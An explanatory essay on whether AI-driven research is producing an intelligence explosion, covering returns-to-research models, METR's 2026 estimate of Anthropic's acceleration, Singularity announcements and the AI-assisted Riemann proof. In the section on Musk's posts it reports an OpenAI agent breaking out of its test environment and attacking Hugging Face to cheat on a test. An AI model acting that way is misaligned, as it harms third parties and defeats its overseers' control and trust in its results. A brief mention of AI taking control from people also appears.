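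Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, reply that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient too. The loop might therefore shorten the steps that slow it down. This reply works well for experiments of a fixed size, but less well if researchers can only learn what they need from the largest model they can train, because they would use the efficiency gains to train an even larger one.

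Tasks that only people can do could also become a bottleneck. In the model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, research capacity grows as software becomes more efficient and as AI takes over the remaining human tasks. The slower of the two determines how much research capacity grows in the long run.

Progress can still be rapid when a bottleneck limits its speed. If research became ten times faster and then stopped accelerating, Thorstad would be right that growth was not runaway, but developers would make a decade's progress every year.

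### Intelligence may not be one quantity

Good wrote as if intelligence were something a machine could have more or less of. Critics doubt that any single quantity should be called intelligence, especially one that applies to both people and machines.

Thorstad concludes that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. The best chip had about 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. He also cites research showing that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings. The research found similar results for weather forecasting and predicting the shapes of proteins.

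Ord answers that a chess rating is a logarithm, so every further 400 points multiply the odds of winning by ten. A program that gains 400 points every decade improves linearly in rating and exponentially in its odds of beating a fixed opponent, so the shape of the curve depends on the scale.

The model of returns avoids this problem because it defines S by the amount of research the software does, which can be counted without deciding what intelligence is. But this makes it a model of something narrower than Good had in mind. Ord calls such a process a "labour explosion", because the AI researchers become more numerous without necessarily becoming any smarter. A million copies of one researcher might not even do a million times the work. *Rebooting the Singularity*, which Davidson co-wrote, defends the intelligence explosion. When one of its authors presented it on an online forum, a commenter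 objected that identical copies wouldn't bring new ideas and training with them, as newly hired people do. The author replied that engineers can retrain and come up with new ideas, and that a company that keeps hiring people has to settle for less and less talented ones. The commenter answered that a company staffed entirely by copies of one engineer would entrench that engineer's blind spots. Both effects are real, and it is hard to say which would matter more at very large numbers.

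Chalmers dealt with the problem differently, by dropping the word "intelligence". His revised argument requires one ability that improves itself, such as programming, and a second ability that people care about and that improves with the first. For example, an AI good at writing AI programs might write one that was better at both programming and scientific reasoning. But the argument also assumes that the two abilities are linked, and that assumption could be wrong. Ord points out that an explosion that relied on answers a computer can check might leave AI no better than people at work where it is hard to say what counts as a good answer.

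### Why the loop need not be fast

A loop is self-reinforcing if its output adds to its input, as in a savings account or the Chicago pile. Thorstad calculates that if intelligence grew by 2 percent a year, it would increase a thousandfold in almost 350 years, although each gain would build on the last. At the other extreme, he describes a model by Nick Bostrom in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

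Ord argues that people who model intelligence explosions have given too little attention to the *generation time*, the time one round of self-improvement takes. In most of their equations, every small improvement starts to help immediately. But somebody has to design, train and test a new system before it can help with the next one. If each round takes at least a month, for example, only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date. If each round also brings a finite gain, the total stays finite, however large those gains are. For growth to reach infinity at a finite date, the generation time has to shrink towards zero quickly enough for infinitely many rounds to happen before then.

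In the table's row for r = 2, the ninth doubling would take about three weeks and the twenty-first less than nine hours. If developers needed a month to train and test each new model, progress would fall behind the formula at about the ninth doubling, unless each new model was more than twice as good as the last. By then the software would already be more than 250 times better than at the start.

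Some loops are much quicker than this. In seconds, an AI can rewrite the surrounding program that gives it tools and instructions. Ord expects such loops to run out of improvements soon if the model itself stays the same. Improving the main stage of training takes months, and developing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades.

Ord thinks progress could plausibly go through several phases. It begins at the pace of human research, then speeds up as AI takes over the work and each round of improvement gets shorter. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth settles into a much faster exponential, and it finally levels off as improvements run out. Growth rates would rise during the second phase, but, as with Kurzweil's double exponential, ability need not become infinite by any particular date. If an AI's ability grew by 10 percent one month, 20 percent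 the next and 30 percent the month after, and the pattern continued, its ability would still be finite on every date.

*Rebooting the Singularity* argues that a weak version of the claim is nearly as worrying for AI safety as the strong one, and much easier to defend. Ord's account of the dangers supports this, because neither of the two problems he describes requires growth to keep accelerating. He expects faster AI research to outpace work on safety, and he expects larger jumps between successive models to give society less chance to learn from harm done by moderately capable systems.

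## AI systems doing AI research in 2025 and 2026

Good's argument starts from a machine that designs machines better than any person can. AI companies have not built such a machine, but AI systems now do enough of the companies' research that people are trying to measure how much they speed it up. The results are rough, and the companies keep much of the evidence secret.

### Three loops and three explosions

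AI could improve AI through hardware as well as software. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), published by the research group Forethought, describes three feedback loops. In the *software* loop, AI systems find better training methods, data and ways to use a trained model. In the *chip technology* loop, they make each chip more powerful by taking over the research of companies such as Nvidia, which designs chips, and ASML, which builds the machines that print them. In the *chip production* loop, robots increase the number of chips by mining the materials and building and running the factories.

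Each loop has a delay. Training a leading model takes about three months, though adjusting a finished model is much quicker. Factories can start making chips to a new design within weeks, but might need a year to make as many chips as already exist. A new factory takes years to build.

Davidson and colleagues expect AI to take over software research first, because it happens entirely on computers that AI companies control, and chip production last, because it needs advanced robots. The earlier loops would keep running when the later ones started, so the three loops could drive three kinds of intelligence explosion:

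| Explosion | Loops it needs | Longest delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Room for growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Software | Months | about 50% | 10^12-fold |
| AI-technology | Software and chip technology | Many months | about 75% | 10^18-fold |
| Full-stack | All three | Years | about 90% | 10^23-fold |

The last column is an estimate of how far "effective compute" (computing power combined with software efficiency) could grow before reaching physical limits, using energy captured on Earth. All these numbers are very rough, and the chances leave out regulation and war.

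The full-stack explosion is the slowest to start but the most likely to accelerate. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, so doubling the input at least doubles the output unless raw materials become harder to get. If the robots also design better robots, the output more than doubles. An argument that the software loop will fizzle out, such as Thorstad's, doesn't rule out an explosion that begins years later in factories. A software explosion could happen inside one American company, while a full-stack one would probably draw in countries with large industries, such as China.

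Davidson and colleagues think a takeoff lasting minutes, hours or days, which Bostrom considered in 2014, is very unlikely because training takes months and computing power is limited. They also use "intelligence explosion" more broadly than Good did, to include a single large increase in the pace of progress when AI replaces human researchers, after which the pace stays level.

### Estimates of r

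The software loop accelerates only if r, the returns to research, is above 1. To estimate r from past progress, researchers measure how much less computing power a program needs to get the same result than it did some years earlier, and estimate how much research went into the improvement. They then divide the number of doublings in efficiency by the number of doublings in research. For example, if efficiency rose eightfold (three doublings) while total research quadrupled (two doublings), r was 1.5.

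Davidson and colleagues report that Epoch AI found values of r from 0.8 to 3.5 across several fields of software. For AI software overall, they cite an estimate of 1.2 by Davidson and Houlden, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. In the simple model of returns, an r of 1.2 means that each doubling of software quality takes 89 percent as long as the one before. At 3.6, each doubling takes only 61 percent as long as the one before, while at 0.4 it takes 2.8 times as long, so progress soon becomes very slow. The evidence is consistent with all of these values, which is why Davidson and colleagues put the chance of acceleration at only about half.

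More data of the same kind may not narrow the range much. AI companies have hired more researchers and bought more chips for experiments at the same time, so it is hard to tell which produced the gains. A software explosion would multiply only the researchers. Davidson and Houlden's estimate covers only researchers' thinking, so it depends on a judgment about how much past progress to credit to experiments.

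Historically, the computing power that a dollar buys seems to have doubled about five times for every doubling of chip research. That figure includes all inputs, such as laboratories and equipment, and chips are now closer to their physical limits. Davidson and colleagues still think that more than one doubling per doubling of research is likely, and they give the chip technology loop on its own a 65 percent chance of accelerating.

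### METR's study of Anthropic

In 2026 it became possible to ask more directly whether a company that uses AI heavily in its research is improving its models faster than before. The most detailed answer comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the study ran for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, and required the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time employees. METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

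METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. This may be because the index understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the later rise look too steep, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to such tests than its competitors do.

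METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Press reports tended to omit that the estimate applied to well-specified tasks. For example, Scripps News, in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), summarised the result as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

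*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the acceleration in AI progress. METR tentatively guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Outsiders can't check this estimate because it rests largely on evidence that Anthropic redacted. Anthropic told METR that the redactions protected information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not settle the question.

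### Anthropic's own estimates

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". As Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company meets it when its models improve at twice the fastest rate they sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause of the speedup.

In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. The company's central estimate there was just under 2. It thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied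 a speed-up of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

By early November, Anthropic had moved closer to METR's view. According to Cotra, the company wrote in its share offering filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, thought Anthropic had already met it.

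Most outside estimates had been lower. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) recalls that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 during 2026. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement.) Anthropic had put the figure at 1.5 or more in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, six weeks before METR's assessment came out.

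### How much faster the researchers work

Cotra reasons that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast, because progress also depends on things other than their work.

AI improves through better software and through more computing power for training. If only software progress has sped up, it has to go perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall AI progress to double. Cotra widens this range to 2 to 3 because the true speed-up and AI's share in it are both uncertain. Better software comes from researchers' labour and from experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power for experiments stays on its old trend, doubling the pace of software progress takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so researchers need still more help to keep up the new pace.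 Cotra's final, very uncertain estimate is about ten times the labour, which would mean that each researcher gets ten days of work done in a day, including thinking and reading as well as programming.

In October, Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls that the latest model made them 12 times as fast. The polls seem to support Cotra's figure, but people judge their own speed badly. In a METR experiment in 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them about 20 percent slower. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a different survey of Anthropic's staff and found that it provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

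Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, tests such figures by asking what a company would give up to keep its AI. The test uses a model by Greenblatt in which the pace of software research is roughly

(speed of labour)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45

If AI made every researcher seven times as fast, the first term would be about 2.9. To cancel that gain, a company would have to lose 91 percent of its computing power for experiments. Tadepalli doubts that Anthropic's researchers would rather lose that much than lose their AI. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 30 percent of their team's computing power, or 40 percent of its staff, to keep using the best current models instead of the older GPT-5.2. By the same formula, this makes them only about 1.3 times as fast.

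That figure is probably too low as an estimate of everything AI contributes, because GPT-5.2 was already useful. It also comes from another company, and people may be no better at pricing their computers than at judging their own speed. But a gap between 1.3 and 12 is too wide for either number to carry much weight. The estimates are also easy to confuse, because they measure different things:

| Quantity | Speed-up | Where it comes from |
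|---|---|---|
| Progress of Anthropic's models, all causes | 1.9 | Test scores |
| The same, including other developers' models | 1.4 | Test scores |
| Speed of an Anthropic researcher | about 10 | Cotra's calculation from the doubled pace |
| Speed of an Anthropic researcher | 12 | Informal staff polls |
| Speed of an OpenAI researcher, compared with using GPT-5.2 | 1.3 | Tadepalli's calculation from a staff survey |

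### Experiments and computing power

Tadepalli points out that METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training, but not for experiments. If computing power for experiments had grown at twice its usual rate, then under Greenblatt's model, AI systems would improve 1.24 times as fast without any further help from AI. Anthropic also had a good reason to increase it faster, because faster researchers can make use of more experiments. Tadepalli concludes that computing power for experiments probably explains about as much of the acceleration as AI does.

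The numbers only partly support this. Dividing a speed-up of 1.9 by 1.24 leaves a factor of about 1.5 to explain. Tadepalli calculates that gains in researchers' speed like those in the OpenAI survey would add another factor of up to 1.12. Multiplied together, the two factors give about 1.4, which is METR's figure when it includes all developers. A small contribution from AI is therefore enough to explain a speed-up of 1.4, but 1.9 is hard to explain without a large one. If Anthropic bought the extra experiments because AI had made its researchers faster, AI still caused the acceleration indirectly, but a loop that needs more chips in every round can go no faster than the supply of chips allows.

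Greenblatt's formula also assumes that faster thinking can always make up for a lack of experiments, though with diminishing returns. Under the formula, with a fixed number of chips, making researchers 10 times as fast makes software progress 3.5 times as fast, and making them 100 times as fast makes it nearly 13 times as fast. If some experiments are indispensable, the pace of progress eventually levels off, however fast the researchers are. Cotra's calculation makes a similar assumption, so neither rules out computing power becoming a hard limit.

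Lorica reports that METR looked for such limits and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is the best direct evidence against the objection, since METR saw internal data that the critics have not. But Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, so readers have only the conclusion. The finding also covers only a year, while a large software explosion would need many doublings.

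Google DeepMind's progress is some evidence against the idea that AI help with research now decides which company leads. Tadepalli observes that DeepMind's public models caught up with those of OpenAI and Anthropic during 2026, although its published results on automating research looked more like OpenAI's than like METR's account of Anthropic. This isn't conclusive, because DeepMind's unreleased models may still be behind.

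### Faster coding and faster research

Thorstad's point about slow steps applies to programming too. If writing code takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it four times as fast, the researcher gets only 1.6 times as much done, because choosing which ideas to test and waiting for experiments take as long as before.

This does not undermine METR's estimate of 1.9, because METR measured test scores rather than code. Test scores come at the end of the research process, so the estimate already reflects any time Anthropic's researchers lost to slow steps.

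But faster gains on tests may not carry over to other work. Epoch AI found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, and none on a set of unusual machine-learning problems that models had to solve without outside tools. That may be because developers had not trained their models for this kind of test, or because there was too little earlier data to detect a change. METR's result also comes from well-specified tasks, so the doubling may be smaller for work where someone first has to decide what the task is.

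### The forecasts of November 2026

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, hardly changed its forecast dates in August, when Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) published their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. The group then changed them a great deal five days after METR's assessment came out.

In their *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They mean AI so good at research that a company would rather have it without any human researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, who had previously expected the fastest progress, had given it only an even chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would outdo top experts at virtually every task by the end of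 2027.

They estimated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, roughly the result of crediting it with 80 percent of METR's acceleration. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4 percent chance to a figure that high in November 2026. They then kept only the model's runs that matched the figure, and in these the median date for the superhuman researcher was February 2027. This method is weak because the few runs that fit a surprising number may fit it for the wrong reasons, and the group could not confidently explain why its model had been wrong. Its simpler extrapolations, which pointed to dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028, don't have this problem. One of them continued the recent pace of progress without further acceleration and still reached the superhuman researcher by the end of 2027.

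*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collected other changes of mind. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030, and the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano thought AI systems could take control from people within 6 to 12 months. Many others remained sceptical. Because so many of these forecasters were reacting to the same assessment, their agreement adds little to the evidence that assessment contained.

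Tadepalli objects that faster AI research is not evidence that superintelligence will follow soon. AI could become superhuman at improving AI and still need data from medicine, law or business that it can collect only slowly. People who expect superintelligence to take a long time usually cite obstacles like these, which METR's assessment did not cover.

### Three findings that are easy to merge

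AI does much of the work in AI research. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024. Some of the increase is padding, because AI tends to write longer programs than people do, and some is code nobody would have bothered to write by hand. An increase this large would still be hard to explain without AI, but it doesn't show how much sooner the research gets done.

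AI probably also speeds up the work, at least at Anthropic, but the size of the effect is uncertain. METR's estimates of the total acceleration are above 1 in every version of the analysis, though only barely in the lowest. How much of that acceleration comes from AI is a matter of judgment.

Nobody has yet shown that the speed-up keeps growing. METR compared the average rate before October 2025 with the average rate after it, and a single jump to a faster steady pace would produce the same result. The one hint of growth is Mowshowitz's report that an earlier estimate of about 1.7 rose to 1.9 when METR's data included Anthropic's latest internal models. Those models may therefore lie above the previous trend, but both figures fall well within the margin of error.

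The amount of help that researchers get from AI is a poor guide to whether progress will accelerate further. Lifland and colleagues extrapolated this help in August by estimating how long programmers' speed-up factor, minus 1, takes to double. As discoveries get harder, researchers need more help each year just to keep progress at the same pace. The help may well be growing quickly, but that is compatible with no further acceleration.

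Shrinking intervals between equal gains would indicate an intelligence explosion. At 1.9 times their pace before October 2025, Anthropic's models need a little over six months for a gain that used to take twelve. Suppose the next gains of that size took five months, then four, then three, on tests that were chosen in advance and included work whose quality is hard to check. If computing power for training and experiments had grown no faster than before, AI's contribution would be the most likely reason for the acceleration.

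Even that would not prove that r is above 1. As long as people do part of the research, progress can accelerate because AI takes over more of their tasks, but this source of acceleration ends once AI does all of them. If the intervals kept shrinking after that while the supply of chips stayed constant, the software loop would be accelerating by itself.

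## Announcements in 2025 and 2026 that the Singularity has begun

Several public figures have announced that "the Singularity" is already here, without waiting for a series of shrinking intervals or for AI to take over all of the research. They seldom say which claim they mean. Much of their evidence is real, but it often concerns a different claim from the one they seem to be making.

### Altman's event horizon and smooth curve

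Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made the best-known announcement in June 2025. His essay *The Gentle Singularity* opens with "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." The term "event horizon" refers to the claim that we cannot foresee what follows the Singularity, and "takeoff" refers to an intelligence explosion. Later, the essay uses the language of accelerating change, describing progress as exponential and as "one smooth curve".

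Altman wrote that it is hard to imagine what people will have discovered by 2035. But he correctly expected AI systems that "can figure out novel insights" in 2026, thought useful robots might arrive in 2027, and was confident that people in the 2030s would still love their families and swim in lakes. The event horizon claim is in any case about the world after superhuman minds exist, and Altman wrote only that people were "close to building" them.

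Altman may have meant a point of no return, which is what a horizon is for somebody falling into a black hole. Nick Bostrom drew that comparison in a remark quoted in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*. A person would glide over the horizon while everything seemed unchanged. This would fit Altman's comment that the world was so far "much less weird than it seems like it should be". But Altman gives no evidence about whether people can still turn back, which is a separate question from whether they can see ahead. Kahn (2025), in *Past the event horizon?*, read the phrase in yet another way, as the point where AI begins to improve itself.

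Altman's evidence for a takeoff is that scientists report being two or three times as productive with AI, and that AI can help with AI research. He calls this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" and acknowledges that it differs from an AI rewriting its own code without help. He discusses much faster progress only as a hypothetical, saying that progress would be quite different if AI could do a decade of research in a year or a month. People judge their own speed badly, as METR found with programmers, and faster scientists speed up recursive self-improvement only if their discoveries improve AI.

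The smooth curve matches the rest of Altman's essay best. He writes that progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards". That is true at every point on an exponential curve, so it isn't evidence that a takeoff started in 2025 rather than in 1995. If a takeoff did start, the growth rate should have changed.

In July 2026 Altman went further and told a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, points out that Altman expects the transformation to begin while daily life still seems normal, so any new ability could count as another sign of it. It is hard to think of what would count as evidence against his claim.

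### Musk's four posts

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and founded the AI developer xAI, made at least four such announcements on his social network X in 2026.

| Date | Musk's words | What prompted them |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | "Just the very early stages of the singularity" | Moltbook, a social network for AI agents |
| July | "We are in the Singularity" | A post about recent advances in AI |
| 22 November | "Welcome to the singularity" | A claim that Tesla's new driving software is 25 times safer |
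| 22 November | "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity" | A reply to the science presenter Liv Boeree |

Fortune (2026) reported the January post, and Quiroz-Gutierrez reported the one in July. The wording of the November posts comes from weaker sources. One is *Welcome to the Singularity*, a Ticker News item that srmanuel (2026) reposted on a forum. The other, for the reply to Boeree, is Mark's (2026) blog post *Elon Musk*. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 confirms the general content of the posts. According to its article *马斯克回应“黎曼猜想”或被AI攻克* (2026), Musk also called the new proof of the Riemann hypothesis another stunning achievement of superintelligence that day.

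On Moltbook, agents discussed how to automate Android phones, and one complained about its human. This behaviour is odd, but it isn't evidence of how fast anything is growing. Musk added that people use much less than a billionth of the Sun's power. He is right, since they use around one part in 20 trillion, but that only means there is plenty of room for growth.

The advances behind the July post included an incident at OpenAI in which an agent running on two of the company's models broke out of its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to cheat on a test. Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the models were still pursuing a task people had given them, and that OpenAI was able to shut them down. The incident is evidence about how well people control AI, which is very important but separate from all three claims. It does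 illustrate a limited kind of unpredictability, because the researchers set the goal but did not foresee how the agent would pursue it.

A 25-fold gain in a car's safety could be part of an acceleration, but only if earlier versions improved less in the same amount of time. The gain has nothing to do with a limit on foresight, since a safer car is easier to predict.

The reply to Boeree is the most ambitious of the four. If superintelligence has arrived, the intelligence explosion claim implies that it should now be designing better minds, and the event horizon claim implies that the future should be getting stranger and harder to foresee. Musk offers no evidence of either. The Riemann proof is evidence of extraordinary ability in one field, but superintelligence would require similar ability in nearly all intellectual work.

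### The threshold in VentureBeat

VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), published on 27 November, is more careful. It argues that we are "not yet in a post-human Singularity" because people still set the agenda, supply the initial strategies and must interpret the results, but that "the threshold has clearly been crossed". It doesn't say which threshold, though it later argues that AI has changed "the cadence of human discovery", which is a claim about speed.

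The evidence offered is at least the right kind. In ten days AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis and show that VP and VNP, two classes of algebraic problems, are different. It also helped with a proposed quantum theory of gravity and a step towards defining the Standard Model of particle physics on a grid of points. Some of these results are less solid than others. Physicists dispute the theory of gravity, and Nathaniel Craig, who worked on the Standard Model result, called it "far more an answer in principle than an answer in practice".

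### Marcus's dissent

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus answered Altman and Musk in the summer, before the autumn's mathematical results. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, he complains that none of the executives had defined the word and that Musk had been making such claims since 2017. He then tries several definitions and finds that AI meets none of them.

Some of his evidence is irrelevant too. He points out that companies that boasted of replacing staff with AI are quietly hiring again. That counts against an age of abundance, but an intelligence explosion could begin inside one AI company regardless of what other employers were doing. He also says that people can still switch AI off, but that concerns control. On foresight, he says only that he doesn't think we have reached that point, and he cites an entrepreneur who agrees.

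Marcus has a stronger case when he uses I. J. Good's definition. Good's ultraintelligent machine surpasses people in all intellectual activities, so a few clear failures are enough to show that nobody has built one. Marcus takes ten tasks from a bet he made with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage and says current AI can do at most two of them. This refutes Musk's claim of "unequivocal" superintelligence, at least as of the summer. It doesn't rule out a feedback loop, because, as Chalmers saw, an AI would only have to be good at improving AI for the loop to run.

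### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The results that came after Marcus wrote are much better evidence of ability than anything Altman or Musk had cited. Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger, and a formula gives roughly how many there are below any given number. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, implies that the formula's error is about as small as it could be. Apart from some trivial ones, the zeros of a certain function all lie within a strip, and the hypothesis is that they all lie on the strip's centre line.

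On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his announcement at length. Alpöge was working on a way to combine two ideas in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to the corresponding real one. After that, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He thought that one of Claude's suggestions, a chain of about √X steps for numbers up to size X, would make mathematicians fall out of their chairs.

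The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later. Volunteers isolated a statement of the hypothesis that experts had already vetted and used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement. They then ran the proof through several checkers written in different programming languages. Two of the checkers come with a mathematical proof that they cannot accept a false argument. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that all 175,187 files compile without errors and that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms.

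### Whether mathematics is accelerating

VentureBeat estimates that a landmark conjecture used to be settled perhaps once a decade. Häggström (2026) recalls in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* that OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 6 October alone, each solving a well-known and important open problem, and that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed a month and a half later. Mathematics has clearly sped up this year, which supports the core claim of accelerating change in that field.

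It is much less clear that mathematics will keep speeding up. OpenAI published its solutions in bulk, so the publication date doesn't show when its models found them. A powerful new tool also quickly clears a backlog of old problems that earlier tools could not solve. The rate of discovery could then fall again, even if the tool kept improving.

Bauschard (2026), in *We Are Already Entering the Singularity*, treats the three months between a partial result and the full proof as the real news. The partial result came in August, when Anthropic announced that Claude had beaten a decades-old record for how many of the zeros must be on the centre line. But one interval cannot show an acceleration. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, mentions a result in between, an AI proof that no zero in the strip is more than 3/8 from the line. The hypothesis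 says that the distance is always zero. The August result counted zeros on the line, while this one limited how far off it they could be, so the three steps have no common unit and we can't say whether equal gains were taking less and less time.

This sequence gives some evidence that earlier discoveries were helping to produce later ones. Alpöge's timeline starts with a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October and ends on 16 November, so one company's AI mathematics seems to have helped another's within six weeks. Mathematicians have always built on each other's theorems, but usually more slowly.

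### Whether the proofs feed back into AI

An intelligence explosion would require the results to help make better AI. The Riemann hypothesis has no obvious use in designing chips or training models. Bauschard, who argues that the loop has begun, cites a better example, matrix multiplication, which is the basic operation of modern AI.

Multiplying two square tables of numbers with n rows by the school method takes n³ multiplications. Cleverer methods need about n raised to a smaller power, and in October OpenAI proved that a power of 2.25 is enough, down from the previous record of about 2.37. For tables with 10,000 rows, the smaller exponent alone would cut the work about threefold. But the exponent leaves out a method's fixed overheads, which were so large in the earlier record-holding methods that nobody uses those methods in practice. Unless the new method is very different in this respect,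 it will not make AI cheaper to train.

Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks the methods used to get the proof should generalise to making AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including making better AI. He compares the proof to a private company announcing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15 percent. That uranium isn't weapons-grade, but the same production line might soon make some that is.

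How well this works depends on how much of AI research can be tested like a proof. Lean checks even an enormous proof in hours. Researchers can quickly measure whether a program runs faster or a small model scores higher, but checking whether an idea still works in the largest models may take months of training, and there is no exact test of whether a research plan was good. I expect the methods behind the proof to carry over to some parts of AI research much sooner than to others. The measured speed-ups at Anthropic are better evidence of how far this has gone than the proof is.

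Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney object that AI models never edit their own weights (the numbers a model learns in training) while running, and that people start every round of improvement. This is true, but improvement can still accelerate if AI does most of the work in each round and each round takes less time than the last. The continued need for people may limit how fast this happens.

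Bauschard notes that Anthropic and OpenAI published rival proofs of the VP and VNP result five hours apart. This is slight evidence against runaway improvement inside a single company, because a wider gap would be more likely if one of them had been improving its AI much faster than everyone else.

### What the forecasters missed

The proof surprised most forecasters. Mowshowitz reports that in July, forecasters on the website Metaculus still expected a proof in the 2040s, and just before the announcement they expected one in 2035. Many of them had not updated their forecasts recently, so their real expectations were probably somewhat earlier, but still well after 2026. Claude itself put the chance of a proof within a 40-day window at 0.05 percent.

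People had foreseen much of this, though they were wrong about the date. Riemann had called his conjecture "very probable". Yudkowsky points out that for three decades people had named it more often than any other problem as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. At a dinner the night before the announcement, someone asked the computer scientist Scott Aaronson whether a proof by AI was still several years off, and he replied that nobody should be sure of such things any more.

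People can also learn from an error like this, which they could not do if the future were unknowable in Vinge's strong sense, though they may adjust their forecasts too much or too little. On one prediction market, the estimated chance that somebody will settle P versus NP, another famous problem, before 2028 rose within a week from 5 percent to more than 50, which Mowshowitz considers an overreaction.

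### A proof that people cannot yet read

*刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026), a Chinese report on the code, states that only one of the 175,187 files contained any comments. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Buzzard is describing a gap in people's understanding of a proof that already exists, which is different from Vinge's opaque wall, though the two can sound alike. People know exactly what the proof establishes and can study it for as long as they like, which they can't do with an event that hasn't happened.

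The gap has begun to close. Jay reports that the final argument needs only 6.6 percent of the original code and the rest builds the tools for it. Volunteers who tried to delete unused parts could remove only about 8 percent. Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic then worked with Claude to rewrite the whole proof in two shorter versions, less than a week after its release.

| Version | Lines of code | All lines, with comments and blanks |
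|---|---|---|
| Original | about 15 million | 17.4 million |
| Readable | about 300,000 | 477,000 |
| Compact | about 76,000 | 113,000 |

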